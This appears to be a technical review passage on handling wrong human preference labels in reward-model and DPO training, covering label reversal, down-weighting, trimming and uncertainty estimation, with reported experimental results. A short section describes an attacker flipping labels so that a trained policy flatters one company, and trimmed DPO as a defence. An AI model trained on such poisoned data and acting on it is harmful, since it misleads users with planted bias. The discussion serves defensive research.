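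That experiment used labels from a strong reward model, which picked the best and worst of five responses, so it did not test human error. The method also uses the trained model's own margins to identify doubtful labels. This works for close pairs, but if the model has learned a mistake that annotators share, the wrong labels will have wide margins and the method will assign them higher targets.

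## Finding, dropping and reversing suspect labels

A developer can try to find the particular labels that are wrong instead of correcting every label for an average error rate. When each pair has only one label, most methods compare that label with the model's own prediction. These methods rely on neural networks learning general patterns first and fitting the noise in their data later, which *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research to support.

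Suppose 1,000 training pairs each contain a refusal to reveal a private address and a response that reveals it, and annotators preferred the refusal in 950. A reward model soon learns to score refusals higher, which gives the other 50 labels large negative margins. After enough passes through the data, the model could memorise those 50 as exceptions, but until then their high loss makes them easy to find. Finding errors by their loss works only if most labels on similar pairs are correct, and if correct labels are not exceptions to the patterns the model has learned.

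### A vote among ten reward models

Wang and colleagues applied the idea to HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders. The average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so even after training on these labels, the models on average gave the rejected response a higher score than the preferred one.

To test whether negative margins indicate mistakes, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by average margin, divided them into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 relabel each pair. The last column of the table shows the estimated number of clean labels that one label from each group is worth, based on the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule and assuming GPT-4's answers are correct.

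| Average margin | Agreement with GPT-4 | Best treatment | Value in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% | Keep | 0.83 |
| Near zero | 54.4% | Makes little difference | 0.01 |
| Lowest | 16.4% | Reverse | 0.45 |

If a developer knows that a group of labels is wrong 84% of the time, reversing them produces labels that are right 84% of the time. But the lowest-margin group contains only about 3% of the held-out pairs. Many of the pairs with negative margins are much closer to zero, where a reversed label is right only slightly more than half the time.

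Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten equal parts by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. On held-out labels, the models trained on the lowest two parts did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other six parts produced useful models, though the best one did not come from the top part, perhaps because a model learns superficial patterns from very clear pairs.

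When the researchers reversed the labels in the lowest two tenths, those parts became useful for training too. This does not prove the original labels were mistakes, because the sorting selects labels that contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset. A model trained on them alone would learn the opposite pattern even if they recorded the sincere preferences of a minority.

In full training runs, the ranking of the methods depended on the test labels. On the original held-out labels, ordinary training reached higher accuracy than the versions that reversed or softened suspect labels, although its accuracy declined after about 4,500 steps. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, the corrected versions did better overall and fluctuated less. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had overfitted to labelling errors that also appear in the original test labels.

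They then ran PPO without a KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose abruptly late in training, but it grew steadily with the corrected models. GPT-4 rated the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested reversal separately from the other changes. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed every label with a negative margin, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a set of Reddit summaries. They then trained policies with DPO on each dataset with and without the reversals. Reversal raised the win rate over the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. With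 about 4,000 test prompts, chance could explain the gain on summaries but probably not the one on HH-RLHF.

### Limiting the influence of a suspect label

A gentler approach keeps every label but limits how strongly it can affect the scores. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, call their version R³M. It adds an offset $\delta_i$ to the margin $d_i$ of each pair and charges a penalty for using it:

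$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\sigma(d_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|.$$

The offset lets the model account for a strange label without changing the scores. For a given margin, the best offset is

$$\delta_i = \max\Big\{\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - d_i,\; 0\Big\}.$$

The offset is zero as long as the model gives the recorded winner at least a $1-\lambda$ chance. Below that point, the offset raises the chance to exactly $1-\lambda$, and the label affects the scores with a constant weight of $\lambda$. R³M therefore caps every label's weight at $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight of the label that marks "That's a tough one" as better than study advice falls from 0.997 to 0.5, the same as that of the ambiguous running-routine pair.

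The method assumes that errors are sparse. Bukharin and colleagues prove that it recovers the true rewards if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition rules out even a constant error rate of 1%. The proof also sets the penalty at $1/n$ in a loss averaged over $n$ labels. At that level, any nonzero offset adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss, so all the offsets are zero and the guarantee applies equally to the ordinary loss without them.

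The experimental results are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots with three kinds of label error at three levels each, and R³M beat the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 settings. The harshest setting reversed the quarter of labels with the largest gaps in true reward, so the errors were far from sparse. Trained with the ordinary loss in that setting, a running robot earned 9% of the return it could earn with the true reward, compared with 21% when trained with R³M.

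R³M also improved DPO on human labels with no added errors. With Llama-2-7B, it raised the win rate against the starting model from ordinary DPO's 59.9% to 64.1% on HH-RLHF, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on Reddit summaries. Training one DPO model, discarding the pairs with low margins and then training another model reached 62.6% on the summaries but 55.1% on HH-RLHF, below ordinary DPO. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

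R³M gave a positive offset to 1.2% of the HH-RLHF labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summary labels may therefore contain more errors, but these shares also depend on $\lambda$ and on how well the model fits each dataset. HH-RLHF has the larger share of suspect labels when judged by Xu and colleagues' negative margins.

### Tests on simulated robots

RIME drops some suspect labels and reverses others. Cheng and colleagues base its loss threshold on a bound. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, its loss on any wrong label is at least $-\log(1-e^{-\rho})$. When $\rho$ is 0.1, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35, so a threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates the wrong labels from the correct ones. But when the model gives each option in a pair a probability of 0.5, the correct and wrong labels both have a loss of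 0.69, and no threshold can separate them.

RIME adds an allowance to this threshold because the data change as the robot's behaviour changes during training. It drops labels above the threshold and reverses those to which the model assigns a probability below 0.001. It also gives the reward model a warm start by training it, before any labels arrive, to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The table shows the results when 30% of the labels were wrong.

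| Version | Walking robot, return | Button pressing, success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start | 483 | 25.8% |
| Dropping and reversing | 457 | 64.7% |
| Warm start and reversing | 492 | 35.1% |
| Warm start and dropping | 693 | 51.4% |
| All three | 741 | 80.0% |

Dropping labels helped the walking robot only after a warm start, because a poor reward model doesn't reliably identify which labels to drop. Reversing labels improved performance further on both tasks, although results varied widely between runs. A simpler rule that dropped the labels with the highest loss, up to 30% of them, reached 572 on walking and 74.1% on button pressing, so the more elaborate threshold made less difference on button pressing. Even with filtering, halving the number of labels reduced RIME's success rate on button pressing to 38.8%.

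Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with real people, five students with no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a hopping robot that was supposed to learn backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function written by experts, but with only 100 labels RIME trained the robot to do several backflips in a row, and it clearly outperformed ordinary training.

Another approach tolerates wrong labels without trying to identify them. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with a large set of possible reward functions and collect labels in batches of ten. If they expect at most 20% of the labels in a batch to be wrong, they keep every reward function that agrees with at least eight of the ten. As long as no batch has more than two wrong labels, the method never discards the true reward function,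 whichever labels are wrong.

The condition is hard to meet when errors are random. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches will contain more than two errors, and the true reward function has only a 2% chance of remaining after ten batches. The experiments avoided this problem by reversing a fixed share of the labels in each batch and setting the limit to match. With 30% of labels reversed, the method scored 417 on a walking task, compared with 277 for ordinary training and 473 for training on the true reward. When 20% of labels were wrong, setting the limit at 30% did little harm, but setting it at zero hurt performance badly. A developer is therefore safer setting the limit somewhat above the expected error rate, although each batch will then eliminate fewer reward functions.

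### Trimming against deliberate flips

When an attacker chooses which labels to reverse, the developer needs a guarantee that holds wherever the errors are. Trimmed DPO assumes that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels are false. It looks for the policy with the lowest loss on the fraction $1-\alpha$ of pairs which that policy fits best, and ignores the rest.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5% and the attacker falsifies no more than that share of the labels. A policy with the true preferences could leave out every false label, so the policy with the lowest trimmed loss must fit its chosen 95% of pairs at least as well as the true preferences fit the honest labels. At most 5% of the dataset is falsely labelled, so the chosen pairs include honest labels for at least 90% of the dataset. The attacker therefore cannot make the policy fit those honest labels badly on average.

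However, the attacker can influence which honest labels training ignores. The annotator described earlier falsifies one label in 200, always to flatter the same company. If the false labels about that company outnumber the honest ones, a policy that flatters it fits the data better, and trimming removes the honest labels. The overall guarantee still holds, but it doesn't protect the subject the attacker targets. In practice, training may also fail to find the best combination of policy and pairs, since algorithms usually alternate between updating the policy and choosing which pairs to drop.

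### A flip probability for each pair

Fixed-rate corrections use the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates a separate probability $\varepsilon_i$ that each pair's label was flipped, and uses it in place of $\varepsilon$ in the noise-aware likelihood. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and their DPO rewards. It uses the average and absolute difference of each quantity, so the prediction doesn't depend on the order of the responses. When $\varepsilon_i$ is above one half, the gradient with respect to the margin changes sign, and the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label. The method, called FA-DPO, alternates between updating the policy and the regression.

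The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs for a model with a billion parameters. HH_Golden is a version of HH-RLHF with a much wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
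| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO did better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that the flips followed a pattern it could easily learn. The researchers generated the flips with another logistic regression on the same kinds of features, reversing every pair whose flip probability exceeded 0.8. They made the test somewhat harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but real mistakes may have little to do with length. Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, but its win rate was no better (66.9% against 67.0%).

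One of the paper's two main theorems shows that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that it learns the right flip probabilities if the policy's preferences are correct. If both are wrong, the error may be undetectable from the data, because reversing every preference and replacing each $\varepsilon_i$ with $1-\varepsilon_i$ leaves the loss unchanged. The method therefore needs a good starting point. With 20% of HH_Golden's labels flipped, accuracy was between 77% and 85% when the policy and the regression started learning together, and between 97% and 99% when the researchers first fitted the regression using what the policy had learned early in training.

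RE-PO, as Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, describe it, uses an EM-style calculation to divide each pair's weight between the recorded label and its reverse. If the policy gives the recorded winner a probability $p$ and the flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the standard form of this calculation puts the probability that the label is correct at

$$w = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)}.$$

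For the study-advice label, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this probability is 1.1%, so nearly all the weight goes to the reversed label. The formula is the expectation step of the Dawid–Skene model, with the policy's prediction replacing other annotators' votes. In Cho and colleagues' own comparison, RE-PO beat ordinary DPO on 11 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but on only one of the seven that used the largest model.

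Cho and colleagues' own method, PLC-DPO, considers whether a label is correct, reversed or effectively a tie, meaning that the pair provides little evidence about which response is better. It compares the policy's margin for each pair with a running average and calculates a weight for each possibility. The loss for a correct label widens the margin in favour of the response labelled better, the loss for a reversed label widens it in favour of the other response, and the loss for a tie pulls it towards zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO and later applies these corrections most strongly to pairs where one of the three weights dominates.

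Because PLC-DPO compares each pair's margin with the average, it can count a pair as evidence of a reversed label even when the label is correct and the policy agrees with it. This happens, for example, when the pair's margin is 1 and the average is 2. Many pairs will be below average even in a perfectly labelled dataset, although strong initial weights and the preference for confident cases can limit the damage.

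Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, and the next-best method reached 55.5%. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a 7-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO scored only slightly higher than ROPO (56.75% against 56.50%). The main comparison used UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so it doesn't show how well PLC-DPO handles human labeling mistakes.

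Pan and colleagues look for labels that contradict those of similar examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, rates single responses instead of pairs and uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the recorded ratings and the other the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between a rating and a prediction is the distance between their texts in a fixed language model's representation, plus the loss between the rating and the prediction. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share $\kappa$ of the data, so ratings that differ from the predictions for similar texts can remain unmatched and have no effect on training.

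For example, if 20 nearly identical polite refusals have good ratings and one has a bad rating, the bad rating is hard to match. In an artificial example where 40% of the ratings were wrong, setting $\kappa$ to 0.6 left out exactly those ratings. Pan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's true loss, but only for the examples that it keeps. Their argument that these examples contain fewer errors depends on wrong ratings being inconsistent with the ratings of similar responses. Mistakes that many annotators make on similar responses are easy to match, so they remain in the data.

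### The circularity objection

Any method that uses a model's own predictions to judge its training labels can misjudge them, because the model learned from those labels and may have learned their errors.

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs in which the shorter response is better and choose correctly in 76 of them. A reward model that always prefers the longer response will contradict the 76 correct labels and agree with the 24 wrong ones. If the developer reverses every label that the model contradicts, all 100 will be wrong. A new model trained on them will prefer longer responses more strongly, and the next check will find nothing to correct. Averaging ten models doesn't help if all ten learned the same bias from the same data.

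If 60% of people prefer one response, even a perfect reward model will disagree with 40% of honest labels. Such ordinary differences of opinion could explain many of the 25% of labels with negative margins. Reversing these labels doesn't harm the ranking if the model is right, but it makes a 60–40 preference look unanimous and widens the margin far too much. Majority voting has a similar effect, but it uses the opinions of several people.

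Reversing labels can erase a minority's preferences. When one of Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated groups was twice the size of the other, a reward model trained on both groups' pooled labels predicted the smaller group's choices slightly worse than guessing. Reversing every label that the model contradicted would therefore replace about half of that group's choices with the larger group's preferences.

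Evidence from HH-RLHF suggests that false alarms are common. If the AI arbitrator in the *First-Order In-Context Shapley* audit was right, reversing all 450 flagged labels would have corrected 191 and corrupted 259. Flagging the lowest group in Wang and colleagues' data was much more reliable, so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how extreme the flagged labels are.

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues reversed the labels that their reward model contradicted and treated the result as the truth, which creates another circularity problem. RLTHF's reported accuracy therefore partly measures how well one reward model reproduces another's corrections. The reversal test avoids this problem because Claude judged the trained policies' responses directly.

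### Checks from outside the model

Warm starts reduce mistakes caused by judging labels too early, and both RIME and FA-DPO depended on them. But a model also learns easy biases early. If longer responses usually win in the training data, the model may learn to prefer length before it learns to recognise a correct answer, and a warm start will then make that bias look like an established pattern.

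The developer can test the corrections on a small trusted subset by paying experts to judge a random sample of 200 flagged pairs again without seeing the original choices. This estimates the share of flagged labels that are wrong to within about seven percentage points. If the share is well above one half, reversing the labels is worthwhile, and if it is near one half, dropping them loses almost nothing. The developer should separately check labels that favour shorter responses and labels from any group whose preferences might differ, since corrections can be right on average but often wrong for these labels. Checking a sample of unflagged labels is also useful because it can reveal mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

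An outside judge that never saw the labels is cheaper and can check the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues' filter worked well partly because its scores came from a gold reward model, and GPT-4 had a similar role in Wang and colleagues' tests. GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators on 91% of their comparisons, and the evaluators agreed with one another on 93%. But language models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so Xu and colleagues told theirs to value brevity. If the judge and the reward model share a bias, their agreement doesn't show that the annotator was wrong.

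The best evidence for human rechecking comes from RLTHF. A language model labels all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by margin. RLTHF automatically reverses the labels with the most negative margins, sends the next most suspicious to people, and trains a new reward model. It counts each human label four times and leaves out many doubtful labels that nobody has checked. The table shows accuracy before and after five rounds, starting with labels from GPT-4o mini.

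| Version | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, no extra weight or dropping | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the reward model could hardly improve on the labels it started with. Human labels also made little difference when they had no extra weight and the doubtful labels stayed in the training data. The full method used new human labels for only about 5% of the dataset. The experiments simulated these with labels that Xu and colleagues had already corrected using a reward model. Real annotators would probably be less consistent, and the gains smaller.

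*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines human checking and automatic curation on a much larger scale. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs, had people verify some of the labels, and used language models guided by those judgments to curate the rest. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs and reported the best results at the time on seven benchmarks. Based on ablation tests, they attribute part of the improvement to careful curation as well as to dataset size. This supports using people to guide automatic corrections, but the benchmark results don't show how many of the discarded pairs expressed legitimate minority preferences.

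## Measuring how uncertain a reward model is

Uncertainty methods estimate how much a margin would change if the developer retrained the reward model on other labels, which the margin alone does not show. Most of them give each response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, from which the developer builds an interval $r \pm c\,u$. A more cautious developer chooses a larger multiplier $c$, which widens the interval. The ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF gave the running-routine pair an average margin of almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.22. With $c = 2$, the interval for the margin runs from about −0.44 to 0.44, so the predicted share of people who prefer the first response is between 39% and 61%.

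An average prediction of 50% can mean two quite different things. Two reward models might each give response 1 a 50% chance, or one might give it 95% and the other 5%. If $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average, the variance of the next label splits into two parts:

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_k\, p_k(1-p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{var}_k\, p_k}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

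The total uncertainty is 0.25 in both cases. When the models all predict 50%, all of it is aleatoric. When they predict 95% and 5%, about 0.05 is aleatoric and 0.20 is epistemic, so more labels should help a great deal.

### Ensembles and cheaper substitutes

An ensemble of $K$ reward models uses the mean of their scores as $r$ and the standard deviation as $u$:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r)^2}.$$

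The members usually start from the same language model and differ in their random seeds. Some developers also give each member a different random selection of the labels.

Training several whole models takes a lot of compute. One kind of ensemble uses less by keeping a single language model fixed and training many small networks, called heads, on its embedding of each response (the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model). Another trains several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change the behaviour of every layer. Dropout needs only one model. The developer leaves dropout on after training and scores each response several times, with a different part of the network switched off each time. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared ensembles with last-layer dropout on simulated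 control tasks and found that ensembles gave the best results for choosing which comparisons to label.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions may not track its errors well. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this on Reddit summaries in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and used it to label training sets of the same size or smaller for the ensembles. The correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so spread explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. In a separate test on human labels, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that spread tracked error poorly because the members all started from the same pretrained model and were too similar.

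Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. Their accuracy on held-out preference pairs hardly varied. But given 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also gave each other's top responses higher scores than models from other runs did, so an ensemble with shared pretraining understates the uncertainty.

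### Scores that differ by a constant

Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 3 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so each member of an ensemble can settle on a different constant. Here three models score responses A and B:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | Score of A, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
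| Model 3 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The models agree closely that A is better, but with $c=2$, A's interval runs from −4.2 to 8.2 and B's from −5 to 7. If the developer subtracts each model's average reward for the pair, A's interval shrinks to 0.4–0.6, and the predicted preference for A is between 69% and 77%.

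Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during training by adding a small multiple of $(r_w + r_l)^2$ to the loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser. This penalty is zero whenever $r_w = -r_l$, however large the margin. Its weight should stay small, because if responses A, B and C are all compared with one another, every sum is zero only when all three scores are zero. Without centring, each model's scores can be off by an arbitrary constant, so the minimum or median score across an ensemble is also meaningless. When only the comparison matters, a developer can instead measure the spread of the margins, where the constants cancel.

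### A linear head with a Laplace approximation

A Bayesian linear head needs no ensemble. It multiplies the embedding $z$ of a response by a vector of weights to get a score, and starts from a prior assumption that the weights are near zero. The Laplace approximation describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights as a normal distribution centred on the best fit. The uncertainty of a score is then

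$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I,$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the winner and loser in training pair $i$, $w_i$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the fitted margin, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. $H$ records how much the training pairs reveal about each feature.

Suppose an embedding has two features, friendliness and legal accuracy. In 99 training pairs the responses differ only by one unit of friendliness, and in the other three they differ only by one unit of legal accuracy. With $\lambda = 1$ and every $w_i$ set to 1, $H$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One unit of friendliness has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and one unit of legal accuracy has $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. A response with one unit of each has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.01+0.25} \approx 0.51$.

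The constant also distorts this uncertainty estimate. If a third feature records the topic of the prompt, it has the same value for both responses and cancels in every training pair, so only the prior limits its weight. A friendly response with one unit of that feature would have an uncertainty of about 1.0 instead of 0.1. Replacing $z$ with $z_1 - z_2$ fixes this by giving the uncertainty of the margin, where the feature cancels.

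Some developers set every $w_i$ to 1 to save computation, as in the example. The labels then do not enter $H$, so reversing every label would leave $u$ unchanged. With the proper slopes, random flips make the interval narrower. Take 100 labels on one kind of pair, where 90% of people would prefer the same response, and ignore the prior. Clean labels give a margin of 2.20 with a standard deviation of 0.33. At a flip rate of 25%, the margin falls to 0.85 and the standard deviation to 0.22, because the logistic curve is steeper near zero. The two-deviation interval then runs from 0.41 to 1.28, far below the correct margin. The interval measures how precisely the labels determine the fitted margin, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes how people produced them.

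### Models that output a variance

A reward model can also output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, as in the distributional models that represent differences between people. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, call their version PURM. It averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible margins:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(d)\big], \qquad d \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1-\mu_2,\; s_1^2+s_2^2\big).$$

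Ordinary preference labels are enough to train a reward model that predicts a spread as well as a mean, because training raises the probability the model gives to the labels. If the mean margin contradicts a label by 2 points, increasing the margin's standard deviation from 0 to 3 raises the label's probability from 12% to about 28%, so training widens the spread. If the mean margin agrees with the label by 2 points, the same increase lowers the probability from 88% to 72%, so training narrows the spread.

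PURM does not use $s$ directly as its uncertainty. It calculates how much a response's score distribution overlaps with that of another response,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 s_1 s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right),$$

and averages this over many other responses. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 1 for equal means, 0.61 for means two points apart and 0.14 for means four points apart. A response with an exceptionally high score therefore overlaps with few others and looks certain, even if the high score is a mistake.

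To test PURM on noisy labels, Sun and colleagues reversed different shares of the training labels. PURM's average uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell, while the spread of a five-model ensemble did not follow this pattern. They count this as a success, and it is one for a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. But it also means that PURM's average uncertainty is about the same with 90% of the labels reversed as with 10%.

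The comparison is also weaker evidence against the ensemble than it looks. Random flips shrink the margins of all five members in much the same way, so their spread has little reason to follow the flip rate. Smaller margins bring the means closer together and increase the overlap even if $s$ stays the same, so an ordinary reward model's margins might have tracked the noise just as well. The same explanation could apply to a second test, in which PURM's uncertainty was higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, while the ensemble's spread was similar everywhere. Arbitrary constants in the ensemble's scores may have hidden real differences in that test.

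### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four uncertainty estimators under the same conditions: an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout in a DPO-trained model with 20 random masks, and a Bayesian linear head. It focuses on common ensemble and Bayesian methods and does not test models that output a variance.

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which consists of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on 26 million preference pairs. LoRA and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They chose the settings on UltraFeedback (62,000 preference pairs), repeated the training on a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture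 (273,000), and tested everything on RewardBench.

Besides ordinary accuracy, *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}.$$

The study measures calibration by grouping pairs with similar predictions. If a model predicts 80% for a group and the labels agree 70% of the time, the error is 0.10. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors across groups. The bounds have an error only when the observed share falls outside the average interval, so a model with very wide intervals can have perfectly calibrated bounds.

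The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Both use a fixed embedding and did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from plain Qwen3. With plain Qwen3, LoRA and dropout did better than both because they can adapt the language model. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

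Calibration differed less. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the calibration error was below 0.1 for predictions and below 0.01 for bounds. Across all settings, the error for bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of small heads on the largest Qwen3 model.

The ranking score depends heavily on accuracy. If a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.365. If the developer then shrinks every interval to zero width, all 100 predictions become confident and the score rises to 0.397. The researchers limited calibration error when choosing settings, which gives some protection against this. Still, the Skywork models' advantage may come largely from better predictions, since they had already learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many pairs as the new training sets contained. A Bayesian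 head's interval reflects uncertainty only in that head's weights, so errors in the Skywork embedding do not widen it.

*RewardUQ* did not add wrong labels to its training data or train policies with the resulting rewards. Its results can guide how to build an estimator, but they don't show whether a higher ranking score leads to better training or more reliable detection of bad labels.

### Intervals when annotators differ

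Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive intervals for a reward model trained on feedback from annotators who are not equally reliable. An annotator with characteristics $x$, such as age and education, prefers response 1 with probability $\sigma\big(g(x)\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses and $g(x)$ is the annotator's reliability. When $g = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When $g = 0$, the annotator guesses, and when $g$ is negative, the annotator tends to pick the worse response.

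The method estimates the reward weights and $g$ together, which makes the rewards less certain. With $n$ labels, the covariance of the reward weights is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(I_{rr} - I_{rg}\, I_{gg}^{-1}\, I_{gr}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $I_{rr}$ is the information one label carries about the reward weights, and $I_{gg}$ is the information it carries about $g$. The subtracted term is the information lost because the data cannot fully distinguish a small reward difference from an unreliable annotator. The result replaces $H^{-1}$ in the linear head's formula.

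The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features, that $g$ has a known form, that the fitting procedure starts close enough to the truth, and that the labels are independent and far outnumber the weights. In simulations with five weights, 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92–94% of the time with 200 labels and 95% with 600. The application to PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings, is much further from these conditions. It has about 34,000 training pairs for 2,048 reward weights, or 16 pairs per weight, compared with 120 labels per weight in the larger simulation. Many pairs also come from the same person, so their labels may not be independent.

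In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference, −1.14 to 1.18, includes zero, so the reviews are tied. In another, two replies to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe scored 1.445 and −0.101. The interval for that difference, 0.38 to 2.71, is entirely above zero, so the first reply clearly wins. It uses tequila instead of vodka, but the second reply drifts into unrelated messages.

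These intervals are probably too wide for comparing responses. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, reasoning that the answers come from different language models. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the score difference should be calculated from the difference between the two sets of features. The two published intervals have nearly identical widths, as one would expect if most of that width came from features that all responses share.

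The estimates of $g$ also require caution. In PRISM, people aged 55 to 64 and people somewhat familiar with language models had higher estimates of $g$ than the baseline groups. Liu and colleagues call $g$ rationality, but someone with unusual tastes would also get a low value, because a single shared reward predicts that person's choices badly.

### Errors that every model shares

The spread can be narrow even when the labels are wrong. If most annotators preferred responses with dead links, every member of the ensemble learns to score those responses highly. Training each member on its own random sample of the labels doesn't help, because the same mistake dominates every sample.

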